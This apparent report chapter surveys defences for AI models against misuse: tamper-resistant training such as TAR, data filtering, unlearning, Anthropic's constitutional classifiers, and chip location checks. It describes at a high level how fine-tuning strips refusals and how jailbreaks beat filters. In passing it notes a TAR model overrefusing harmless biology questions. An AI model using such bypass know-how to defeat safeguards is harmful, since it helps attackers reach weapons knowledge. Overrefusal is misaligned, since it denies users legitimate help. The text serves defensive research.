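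The Federation of American Scientists credits American action with keeping the number of countries with nuclear weapons to nine when perhaps 40 more could build them, though some of the 40 may never have wanted any. In a 2001 history, Bunn ranks security fears, the desire for status and domestic politics above technology as causes of proliferation. Bunn also doubts that new, more resistant reactors would do much unless nearly everyone adopted them, since the older technology would still exist.

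The restraints that Miller describes may also be weakening. American companies had won export orders for only four of the 60 reactors under construction in 2017, so the United States has less nuclear trade to withhold. In their 2020 study *Toward a More Proliferated World*, the Washington research centres CNAS and CSIS expected sanctions to become less effective as countries found ways around them and American financial dominance eroded.

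## Training open-weight AI models to resist tampering

A government that owns a reprocessing plant can undo most of the protective features built into it. Someone who downloads an open-weight AI model has at least as much control over the weights, and a little fine-tuning is often enough to stop the model from refusing dangerous requests. Researchers have therefore tried to train models whose safeguards survive changes to the weights. The best-known method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), seemed to show in 2024 that this was possible, but independent tests found it much weaker than its developers had reported. As of late 2026, researchers still have no such method that reliably stops a determined attacker.

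### Why refusals and filters do not bind the holder

Developers teach a model to refuse by showing it harmful requests paired with refusals and adjusting its weights until it refuses such requests. This behavior is stored in the weights, so anyone who can change them can train it away. A few harmful examples can be enough, as Hossain, Kowal and colleagues note in *TamperBench* (2026). Even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals, so a hospital that adapts a model to its medical records may damage the safeguards by accident.

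Filters are even easier to avoid, because they are separate programs that anyone with the weights can leave out. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) points out that access rules are equally useless once the weights are public. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, think it is still worth publishing a filter with the weights, because it prevents accidents and deters unsophisticated users.

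Another approach, called unlearning, trains a finished model to do badly on a hazardous subject, so that an attacker who removes the refusals finds nothing useful behind them. Ordinary unlearning does not last either. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a survey by 22 researchers, report that attackers could consistently undo the leading methods within dozens of fine-tuning steps. (A step is one small adjustment of the weights after the model has processed a batch of examples.)

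### How TAR works

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) presents TAR, which is designed to resist an attacker who has the weights and can fine-tune them in any way, but has limited computing power, such as enough for 500 fine-tuning steps. The paper excludes attackers who could afford a large fraction of the original training cost, because they could train an unprotected model from scratch. It also excludes jailbreaks, which change the request rather than the weights.

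The idea is to rehearse the attack during training. For hazardous knowledge, the procedure is:

1. Give the model an ordinary unlearning safeguard, which scrambles how it represents hazardous text internally.
2. Tamper with a copy of the model by fine-tuning it for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
3. Measure how well the tampered copy can handle hazardous text.
4. Work out which changes to the weights would make the tampered copy do worse, and which would keep the original good at ordinary text.
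5. Apply both sets of changes to the original, then go back to the second step with new simulated attacks.

Tamirisa and colleagues ran this cycle 750 times. In simplified notation, they looked for the weights θ that minimise:

a × E[T(attack(θ))] + b × R(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the model's weights after a simulated attack, and E is the average over the simulated attacks. T is a penalty that is small when the tampered model still fails at the hazardous subject. R is a penalty that grows when the untampered model gets worse at ordinary text, or when its internal activity on such text drifts from what it was before. The numbers a and b weight the two penalties. For biosecurity and cybersecurity, a was 4 and b was 1, which gave more weight to resisting tampering.

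Working out exactly how each original weight affects the model after 64 steps of tampering would take too much computation. TAR instead finds the weight changes that would make the tampered copy worse and applies them to the original, as if the attack had shifted the weights by a fixed amount.

The choice of T mattered a great deal. An earlier method rewarded the model for making the attacker's errors as large as possible. Tamirisa and colleagues found that this produced huge errors in the first few steps of an attack, but the attacker quickly recovered. They instead rewarded uncertainty, so that the tampered copy would spread its predictions evenly over the possible next words. With this target, the simulated attacks eventually failed at every step.

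### The reported results and the cost

The main tests used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a fairly small open-weight model from Meta, and covered biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. The researchers measured hazardous knowledge with a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions. The questions ask for expert knowledge close to the dangerous material but not for the dangerous material itself. Each has four possible answers, so guessing scores about 25 percent. The team then attacked each protected model in up to 26 ways, by default for 500 steps, and averaged the scores:

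| Score (percent correct) | Biosecurity | Chemical security | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous subject, no safeguard | 70.5 | 47.8 | 46.4 |
| Best rival method, after tampering | 61.3 | 44.3 | 41.3 |
| TAR, before tampering | 28.1 | 28.4 | 23.6 |
| TAR, after tampering | 35.2 | 27.1 | 28.6 |
| Ordinary subjects, no safeguard | 67.3 | 68.2 | 68.2 |
| Ordinary subjects, TAR | 54.7 | 56.5 | 60.7 |

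After tampering, the rival methods lost most of their effect, while models trained with TAR still scored close to chance. But TAR also lowered scores on ordinary subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points. Guessing alone would score 25 percent, so this loss is about a quarter of the ordinary knowledge the test can detect. Few developers would accept that in a model they wanted people to use.

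TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After tampering, 64 percent of harmful requests in a standard set of jailbreaks succeeded against the TAR model, compared with 73 percent against the ordinary model. The TAR model's conversation score fell from 8.1 to 6.3.

Tamirisa and colleagues also reduced their claim about how much fine-tuning TAR could resist, from up to 5,000 steps in an early version of the paper to hundreds in the version published at a conference in 2025. They acknowledged that some kinds of fine-tuning worked better against TAR than others, and expected that later work could easily fix this.

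### What happened when others repeated the tests

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) examines TAR's biosecurity version and RepNoise, a defence that also tries to scramble a model's representation of harmful material. The researchers used only the kinds of attack that each defence's developers claimed it could withstand. They consulted both groups of developers and used a newer TAR model at the request of TAR's developers.

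The results depended heavily on details of the test. Qi and colleagues repeated three of the original attacks on TAR five times each, using its developers' software and varying only the random choices that fine-tuning normally involves. The published scores fell within the range they got, so they had not been misreported. But for each attack, the highest of the five scores was above 60 percent, not far below the unprotected model's score. RepNoise, whose original tests had left out this randomness, had the same weakness. Using other standard software or slightly different settings also changed the results substantially.

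An early TAR model scored close to chance on questions in the usual format. When the examiners changed the format slightly and had people or another AI model read its full answers, it scored above 45 percent, even though no one had tampered with it. The newer TAR model did not have this problem, but it was so cautious that it refused harmless biology questions. It also answered some harmful requests that the original Llama model would have refused, a side effect the first tests missed.

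Averaging results across attacks hid the worst cases. Of the 28 attacks in the early version of the TAR paper, 20 were variations on one approach with the same data, and only two were of the kind that worked best. If 26 attacks left a model guessing at 25 percent accuracy and two brought it back to 65 percent, the average would be about 28 percent. That would look like success, but an attacker needs only one method that works.

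Qi and colleagues also doubted that either defence had removed the targeted information. Both models could regain much of their lost ability without being retrained on the hazardous material, so it must still have been in the weights in some form. A low score on a test of hazardous knowledge can mean that a model lacks the knowledge, or only that something stops it from giving the answer in that test. The two look the same before release, but the second is much easier to undo afterwards.

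They advised making narrower claims. A safe's TL-15 rating means that it has withstood an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, not that nobody will ever open it. A tamper-resistant model could have a similar rating that specifies the kinds of tampering, the effort allowed and the worst result. Testers would also have to design attacks against the model's particular defence, since a defence can easily pass tests designed for something else.

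### Measuring durability

A useful measure of tamper resistance has to account for both safety and ability, because overwriting a model's weights with random numbers would make it perfectly resistant to tampering but useless. It should also account for when a safeguard fails. A safeguard that holds for 400 training steps is better than one that fails after 50, even if both have failed by step 500.

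Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, combine these in a single score. They fine-tune a model for 500 steps to recover biosecurity knowledge and stop every 100 steps to test it. Safety is the share of hazardous questions that the model gets wrong, and capability is its average score on three general tests. At each point t they multiply the two, and then add up the results over the whole attack:

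tamper resistance = ∫ safety(t) × capability(t) dt

The metric multiplies safety by capability at each point in the attack, adds up the results, and scales the total so that a perfect model would score 1. Multiplying penalises a model that keeps one quality by giving up the other. A model with a safety of 0.6 and a capability of 0.6 scores 0.36, while one with 0.95 and 0.15 scores only 0.14, although their averages are 0.6 and 0.55. Multiplying at each point also stops a model from getting credit for being safe at the start of the attack and capable at the end.

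TAR's model scored lowest of the 11 tested, at 0.145. Over the attack, its safety averaged 0.917 but its capability only 0.144. Guessing every answer would give a safety of 0.75 and a capability of around 0.25, so the tampered model answered both kinds of question less accurately than a guesser would. It had probably stopped giving usable answers to anything. An attacker would get little from such a model, so this is a partial success for security, even though its score is that of a failure.

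The other results are harder to interpret. An unprotected Llama model scored 0.316, and the best of the three defended models scored 0.321. With only 100 questions in each test, that difference is too small to be meaningful. Microsoft's small Phi-3 model scored best without any special defence. A model can do well on this measure because it learned little biology in training, which makes it safer but provides little evidence about any defence.

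TamperBench measures how models hold up under worst-case tampering. Hossain and colleagues tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, five of which had added defences, including TAR. They searched for the settings that most damaged each model's refusals, but counted an attack only if the model lost no more than 10 percent of its score on a general test. Without that limit, some tampered models complied with every request but were too badly damaged to give useful help. Harmfulness was scored from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. All 21 models reached at least 0.74 under some attack.

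The worst case is the better guide for deciding whether to release a dangerous model, because attackers can choose their method and share it. TamperTest's score better indicates how much work a defence adds for attackers. TAR's main claim was about knowledge, but TamperBench measured refusals, so its result does not settle how well TAR hides a model's knowledge.

### The state of the field in 2026

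Casper and colleagues list 16 open problems in managing the risks of open-weight models, from choosing training data to tracing copies after release. They found that developers of defences against tampering often report that their models withstand thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples or steps. But when other researchers test the same defences, the best hold for several hundred steps, and those that last longest tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

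Many newer methods follow TAR in simulating attacks during training. Others prune parts of the model, add noise to its internal activity, or change the training objective. SEAM, a defence from 2025, deliberately ties harmful and ordinary abilities together, so an attacker can still train the refusals away, but the harmful fine-tuning ruins the model in general. In TAR, this damage was an accidental side effect. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) found that defences of this general kind remain vulnerable.

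Some researchers would rather teach a model false information about a dangerous procedure than make it forget the true version. Casper and colleagues think this could supplement refusals and unlearning. But the false beliefs do not hold reliably when users rephrase their questions, and they can spread to related subjects that the developer did not want to change.

The survey suggests training models against more kinds of attack, for longer, and perhaps from the start of their training. It also raises the possibility that no method applied to a finished model can make unwanted knowledge hard enough to recover. Leaving the material out of the training data has looked more durable, though *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) disputes this.

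Developers' own testing is far behind the research. When the survey appeared in March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported fine-tuning it for harmful purposes as a test before release. Tse and colleagues, from the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI, now recommend that every developer of such models run this test. They also recommend that developers judge a model by the most dangerous version a well-equipped attacker could make from it, and treat any estimate of the remaining risk as more uncertain than for a hosted model. They cite evidence that the difference in dangerous ability between a protected model and one stripped of its protections grows with the model's size.

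### Is it enough to raise the cost?

Hardly anyone in the field still promises permanent protection. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so a defence can at most make tampering "sufficiently onerous". Supporters think this is still worthwhile because many people who would misuse a model have little skill or patience, and an obstacle that an expert gets past in a day may stop them. Qi and colleagues, despite their criticism, agree that the defences they tested may make tampering harder for some attackers. They also see value in protecting against accidents, since a safeguard that survives ordinary fine-tuning would help a hospital that fine-tunes a model without meaning to remove it.

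Tamirisa and colleagues also argue that American developers have a legal duty to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, and that a developer may be liable if anyone can easily repurpose its model to cause critical harm. A safeguard that slows attackers down could be a reasonable precaution even if it is imperfect.

Casper and colleagues estimate that tampering might take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, even against a model that resists thousands of training steps. A defence that made a $30 attack ten times as expensive would raise the cost to $300, which would deter almost no serious attacker. Data might be a bigger obstacle than computing, because an attacker who wants to restore missing knowledge needs suitable training material, but researchers do not yet know how much this would slow attackers down.

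The case for tamper-resistant training is stronger for the largest models. Tse and colleagues point out that running and fine-tuning these models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so at present mainly well-resourced groups could tamper with them. If the training made tampering take ten times the resources, small groups might be unable to do it.

But only one attacker has to do the work of removing a model's safeguards. Tse and colleagues divide attackers into four tiers, from ordinary users who change nothing to organisations with resources like a developer's own, and they worry most about how the tiers interact. A skilled team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result, which ordinary users can then download for free. Thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards are already in circulation. Making tampering harder would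 therefore help most if it left nobody both able and willing to do the work and publish the result, or if hosting sites removed stripped copies quickly, which they struggle to do.

Delay is also less useful for an open-weight model than for a safe. Fifteen minutes helps a shopkeeper because an alarm can bring the police in that time. Nobody sees an attacker fine-tuning a downloaded model on a private computer, so nobody knows when to respond. The delay could still help if developers and governments used it to prepare for attacks in general, for instance by fixing software flaws before attackers could use a model stripped of its safeguards to find them.

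Developers who doubt that their safeguards will last can delay publishing the model's weights. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3 in 2026. It first let selected security partners test the model under controlled conditions, then opened access through its own servers. It published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations, and until then it could still have decided not to publish them.

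## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of an AI model

Training a model to refuse harmful requests leaves the dangerous knowledge in its weights, and fine-tuning can make the model reveal it. Data filtering removes hazardous text before training, so the model never learns the information it contains.

The two approaches differ much as guarding highly enriched uranium (HEU) differs from removing it. A thief who breaks into a reactor that no longer holds HEU finds no bomb material. But the comparison makes filtering seem harder to undo than it is, because making new HEU takes an enrichment plant, whereas anyone with suitable text and some computing power can teach a model what its developer left out.

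### Filtering step by step

The best-known test of filtering comes mainly from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the British government's AI Security Institute. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep models from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. As in the TAR tests, they measured this with questions on nearby expert subjects. They worked in four steps:

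1. Classify the documents. An existing language model drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. A simple word search then approved every document with fewer than two of these terms, which was more than 90 percent of them. A small AI classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, could examine the rest.
2. Remove the hazardous ones. The strict version skipped the classifier and dropped everything the word search had flagged. That was 8.42 percent of the documents in the main training set and 9.36 percent in a smaller, more specialised set used at the end of training. A milder version used the classifier on the second set and dropped only 4.96 percent of it.
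3. Train new models from scratch on the remaining text, repeating a little of it so that every model trains on the same total amount.
4. Test both hazardous and ordinary knowledge, and compare the results with those of a model trained on everything.

Filtering added less than 1 percent to the computing needed for training. The models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, which are words or word fragments.

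A model could easily game the standard biology questions by always picking the longest answer, which scored 46 percent when random guessing should score 25. The researchers therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder test in which the model could not compare the options. The filtered models scored no better than chance on the harder test, and worse than the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice questions. The researchers found no loss of general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension, but cautioned that removing so much text could have effects that standard tests miss.

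The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of hazardous biology text over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning more than ten times as long as models protected by the best methods applied after training. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles did not restore the missing biology knowledge.

Ten thousand steps is a lot by the standards of this field, but the 305 million tokens amount to only about 0.06 percent of the original training. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that an attacker who already has suitable text could reverse the safeguard for less than $100 of computing. O'Brien and colleagues think getting that text could be the real obstacle, because the documents and questions they used had cost more than $200,000 to produce. Collecting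 dangerous material might cost tens of thousands of dollars and require experts, but nobody has measured how good the material would have to be.

### Anthropic's study and the larger models

Anthropic ran a similar experiment, filtering text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of a medium-sized model's training data. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that this lowered the model's accuracy on hazardous questions from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Guessing would score 25 percent, so filtering cut the model's margin over chance by a third. Its general knowledge, prose and code did not get significantly worse. The researchers did not test whether fine-tuning would restore the lost knowledge.

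The most accurate of the six classification methods they tried relied on a large model that was too expensive to run on a whole training set, so they used it only to double-check documents that a cheaper classifier had flagged. The model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on hazardous questions than one trained with no filter, the opposite of what the filter was meant to achieve. They had tested the classifiers on artificial documents, which may explain why the most accurate method worked so poorly in practice. A developer who relies on a test like this may not discover that the filter has failed until the end of a long and expensive training run.

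Several teams asked in 2026 whether filtering works better or worse as models grow, though none of them trained a model as large as O'Brien's. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in and models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. They removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, so a news story could stay in the training set without its medical phrases. They expressed the effect as a slowdown:

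slowdown = computing used to train the filtered model ÷ computing an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well

For the largest model, document filtering caused about a 30-fold slowdown and token filtering more than a 7,000-fold one. Both slowdowns grew with model size. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) found the same trend in models of up to 5 billion parameters. As the models grew, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened on the removed subjects and stayed small on the others.

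When filtering removes more of a model's ability, the loss is not necessarily harder to reverse. Maiwald and colleagues filtered viral proteins out of the training data for protein models, which learn from biological sequences instead of prose. Filtering hurt the larger models more, but fine-tuning restored nearly all the lost ability for less than $80, even in a model with 3 billion parameters.

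Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed more retraining relative to their original training, and they think retraining could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. But Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed relatively less. Leading models are far larger than any in these experiments and train on trillions of tokens in many languages, so the relative amount of retraining could rise or fall at that scale.

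### Trying to remove knowledge afterwards

Unlearning would be more convenient than filtering because a developer could apply it to a finished model. One method, circuit breaking, diverts the internal activity that hazardous text normally produces. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking suppressed hazardous answers about as well as filtering did, as long as nobody altered the model's weights.

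But the knowledge mostly stays in the weights. Qi and colleagues suspected this of TAR. Tse and colleagues report that very little fine-tuning, even on unrelated material, has defeated leading methods. Circuit breaking also quickly lost its effect when O'Brien's team fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried suppressing a subject while the model was still in training. They filtered out medical documents as usual, but after every 50 ordinary training steps they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. They measured how much medical text an attacker would need before the model could predict medical writing as well as an unfiltered model. The table gives the results in millions of tokens.

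| Protection | 113 million parameters | 224 million | 521 million | 1.03 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Filtering tokens | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during training | 0.39 | 0.47 | 1.58 | 2.09 |

(The last two rows use slightly different settings for the largest model. None of the figures is comparable with O'Brien's 305 million, which came from a test of expert questions.)

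Unlearning added little to filtering at any model size, while suppression during training added more in larger models. Even so, 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01 percent of the largest model's training data. By the end of longer attacks, the suppressed model answered medical questions about as well as the token-filtered one.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried combining filtering with training on false information about hazardous biology. They found no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the models' scores.

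### What filtering does not prevent

A model that never learned a subject can still use information about it supplied in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the relevant abstract with each question. Circuit breaking made models much worse at using such text, so it complements filtering. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it documents.

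The researchers point out that someone who can find the right paper could also read it without a model's help. This is a good reply when the person needs a single fact from a single paper, but a weaker one when the work requires finding and combining dozens of papers. A model's ignorance might still handicap it somewhat in that work. Human experts search the scientific literature better than novices do, and Casper and colleagues think the same could be true of models, though they knew of no direct test in large models.

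Models can also learn a subject from material the filter allowed. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some basic French from scattered phrases in English documents. In the protein experiments, further training on non-viral data alone closed 63 percent of the largest model's original gap on one set of viral tests and 33 percent on another. The language models in the filtering studies were small and lacked the long step-by-step reasoning of current systems, so they are weak evidence about how much a leading model could work out from an ordinary biology textbook.

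Filtering also removes knowledge that honest users need. A word search that flags "pathogen" will also flag a lot of public health advice. Chen and colleagues found that an overly strict filter did most of its damage to ordinary chemistry and biology, and Rathi and Radford's token filter slightly reduced biology scores. Security knowledge may be even harder to filter, because defenders study the same weaknesses that attackers exploit. Casper and colleagues list this overlap as an open question.

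One proposed remedy is to keep the knowledge but control access to it. Roland and colleagues direct most of what a model learns about virology, cybersecurity or nuclear physics into separate modules. The developer can then delete a module before publishing the weights and keep the full model for trusted users. A single training run produced five versions of the model, at a fifth of the cost of training each one separately. The deleted knowledge was about as hard to restore as knowledge filtered out of the training data, at least for an attacker with only half a million tokens of text.

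*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) proposes attaching a marker to hazardous sentences, so that the model gives dangerous answers only when the marker is present. This keeps useful science in the model, but it suits hosted models better than open ones, because anyone with the weights also has the hazardous knowledge.

Filtering seems to work for subjects that depend on precise facts, but much less well for general behaviour such as insulting people or agreeing to harmful requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes a similar distinction between broad fields of knowledge and narrower behaviours. Some models trained without toxic text were even easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model needs some exposure to bad behaviour to recognise it, but can refuse to explain how to make a weapon without knowing how. Rathi and Radford's results fit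 this view, as their token-filtered model learned to refuse medical questions more reliably than the unfiltered one.

### What developers filter and report

Casper and colleagues checked the documentation of ten widely downloaded open-weight model families released between January and October 2025, one from each developer. Six mentioned choosing training data for safety:

| What the documentation contained | Models |
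|---|---|
| A dedicated section | IBM's Granite 3.3 |
| A paragraph | OpenAI's gpt-oss, NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano, Microsoft's Phi-4 |
| One to three sentences | Alibaba's Qwen3, Google's Gemma 3 |
| Nothing | DeepSeek-R1, LG's EXAONE-Deep, Llada-8B, Z.AI's GLM-4.5 |

Some of the six described only the later stages of training, where filtering probably protects less against tampering. A developer that reported nothing may still have filtered. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who conceived the *Deep Ignorance* experiment, told Fortune (2025) that companies keep quiet about their training data because of competition and copyright risk.

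Developers of open biological models have been more specific about what they leave out of the training data. Maiwald and colleagues report that Evo 2, which learns from genomes, was trained without those of viruses that infect plants, animals and other complex organisms, and that ESM3-open was trained without a large set of viral proteins.

In 2025, OpenAI tested how gpt-oss performed after harmful fine-tuning, having filtered hazardous biosecurity material out of the model's training data. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the larger gpt-oss model came within 1.2 percentage points of a leading hosted OpenAI model on practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. Casper and colleagues cite the test as a case in which filtering was ineffective. Because developers rarely say how much they removed or how, outsiders cannot easily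 tell why filtering failed for gpt-oss but worked for O'Brien's team.

OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss could add to biological risk, but open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI had performed about as well, and OpenAI released it. The comparison is reasonable, since withholding a model does little good if an equally capable one is already available. But if every developer compares its model only with what others have already published, each release can look acceptable while the total risk keeps rising. Tse and colleagues warn about this and advise developers to review the cumulative trend. They also recommend treating open-weight models as dangerous at a lower level of ability than hosted ones.

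Z.AI's 2025 documentation did not mention filtering, but in 2026 it helped write that advice, which also describes filtering as one of the most durable defences available. Filtering is less advanced in at least one other 2026 release. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing personal data and sexual or otherwise unsuitable content from the training set, and leaves filters tailored to individual harms for later models.

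## Safeguards around hosted AI models and inside AI chips

A developer that keeps its model's weights private can leave dangerous knowledge in the model and control who can access it. It can also repair a filter soon after someone finds a weakness. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published detailed tests of its filters. Paid testers found them hard to beat on weapons questions, though outside experts broke at least one version. Some governments also want safeguards in the chips that AI models run on. Nvidia, the leading maker of these chips, can already check roughly where some of them are, and the US Congress is close to requiring such checks.

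### Accounts, filters and bans

A developer can start protecting a hosted model before a user types a request, by asking for a verified identity or an employer's name. Classifiers, which are smaller AI models trained to recognise dangerous content, then screen requests and answers. Afterwards the developer can search stored conversations for patterns that no single message reveals, such as a series of innocent questions that add up to one dangerous procedure, and ban the user. A ban does little unless the identity check stops the user from quickly opening a new account.

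Honest and dishonest users often send the same text, so a classifier often can't tell them apart from the text alone. Under tiered access, a developer applies looser filters to users it has vetted, such as vaccine researchers or security engineers. Z.AI did something similar when it gave selected security partners early access to GLM-5.3. Tiered access makes vetted accounts the most valuable ones to steal, and an independent researcher with no well-known employer may struggle to qualify.

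### How Anthropic trained its classifiers

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, described filters that learn from a written "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. They built them in four steps:

1. Write the list. For chemical weapons, explaining high-school chemistry is permitted and purifying restricted chemicals is not.
2. Have a model that has not learned to refuse write questions and answers in every category.
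3. Translate and reword these examples, and add new ones modelled on known jailbreaks.
4. Train the classifiers on the results, along with a pool of harmless requests.

Without the permitted half of the list, the classifiers block too many harmless questions. When a new threat appears, the developer can edit the list and generate new examples.

One classifier checked the user's request and another checked the model's answer. After each token, the second classifier estimated how likely the whole answer was to be harmful, and stopped the answer if that estimate was too high. Because the check ran during writing, users could still see the answer as the model wrote it.

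Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all dangerous questions in a field. The testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours on ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. No tester got answers to all ten with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

The prototype also refused far too many harmless requests, so the researchers built a more practical version. It blocked over 95 percent of jailbreak attempts in automated tests, compared with 14 percent for the model alone. It raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7 percent. The thousands of hours of testing were done on the prototype, not on this version, although people often cite them together with its low refusal rate.

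### Making the filter cheaper

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the request. This worked better but cost 50 percent more, so they put a cheap classifier in front of it and sent only suspicious conversations on to the expensive one:

cost per conversation = cheap check + share sent on × expensive check

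In their first version, the initial check used about a third as much compute per conversation as the second check and passed about 10 percent of conversations on to it. If running the second check on every conversation takes 1 unit of compute, the two-step system takes 0.33 + 0.10, or 0.43, and the initial check accounts for about three-quarters of that.

They then replaced the cheap classifier with a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the guarded model has already calculated while writing its answer. The probe costs almost nothing and sends on 5.5 percent of conversations, so the total falls to about 0.055, an eighth of what it was. For those conversations the system combines both opinions:

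final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe and the classifier work better together than either does alone because they tend to make different mistakes. OpenAI also uses two stages, according to Cunningham and colleagues, but its first stage checks only whether a conversation is about a sensitive topic such as biology.

The table compares the four systems Anthropic tested. A serious weakness here means an attack that got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

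| System | Cost relative to the older system | Serious weaknesses found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older system, two separate classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both sides | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system refused one request in 2,000 during a month-long trial on real traffic. Some of those requests may have been dangerous, so the rate of false refusals is at most 0.05 percent. The older system in the table already refused only 0.073 percent, so the improvement is smaller than Anthropic's comparison with the 0.38 percent reported in 2025 suggests. The added cost fell much more. If the older system added about a quarter to the cost of running the model, as the 2025 version did, the new one adds less than 1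 percent.

### How well the filters held

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found no universal jailbreak. The one serious weakness they found took 30 hours to find. They had found four attacks that worked on all eight questions against the older system, after an average of 27 hours each.

The final system is probably stronger than the older one, but the figures don't prove it. If the two were equally weak, testers would have found 3.7 serious weaknesses on average in 198,000 attempts, and they would have found one or none about 12 percent of the time, assuming that the attempts were independent. The three newer systems' results are too close to rank them.

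Testers working for bounties found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage system without the probe, but experts outside the bounty programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The experts' success is a better guide to what a determined group could do than the bounty results, which are probably more informative about amateurs. The UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart CAISI and the non-profit FAR.AI also tested versions of the classifiers.

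Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks because a novice making a weapon would need reliable, detailed answers to many questions and could not tell right answers from wrong ones. This priority is sensible for novices, but a trained biologist who is stuck on one step needs only one good answer, and an attack that provides it would not count as a serious weakness in these tests.

Getting past a filter can also make the model less useful. Cunningham and colleagues applied two evasion methods to Claude Opus 4 and gave it difficult science questions. Its score dropped from 74 percent to 32 percent with one method and 49 percent with the other. The gap worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find methods that lower performance less.

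These results cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear questions, and would be hard to reproduce for hacking. Few people have a legitimate reason to ask how to purify a nerve agent, but software engineers ask about security flaws every day. A cyber filter as strict as the weapons filter would block many of these engineers, so AI developers have to rely more on knowing who the user is.

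An attacker who needs 30 hours to beat a hosted model's filter spends that time sending suspicious requests to the developer's servers. The developer can notice the requests, close the account and retrain the classifier, but has no such opportunity when someone fine-tunes a downloaded model.

### Checking where chips are

Filters can't stop a group that steals a model's weights or trains its own model, but such a group would need many advanced chips. The United States restricts sales of the best chips to China, and smugglers evade the restrictions by shipping them through other countries. Several proposals would therefore make chips easier to track, much as nuclear designers make plants easier to inspect. Chips are in one way easier to account for than plutonium in a reprocessing plant, because an auditor can count them and read their serial numbers.

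An auditor still has to visit, so engineers have developed ways to check a chip's location remotely. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

greatest possible distance = ½ × speed of light × time for the round trip

Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply reaches a server one millisecond after the server's request must be within 150 kilometres of it. Delaying the reply can make the chip seem farther away, but not closer. Using several servers in different places can narrow down the chip's location.

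Location verification can place a chip to within about 20 miles at best, according to an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not to tell neighbouring data centres apart. Voltgrid News also reports a warning that well-resourced adversaries could make a chip appear to be in a permitted location. Even a correct location does not reveal who is using the chip, and a Chinese company could be renting it over the internet.

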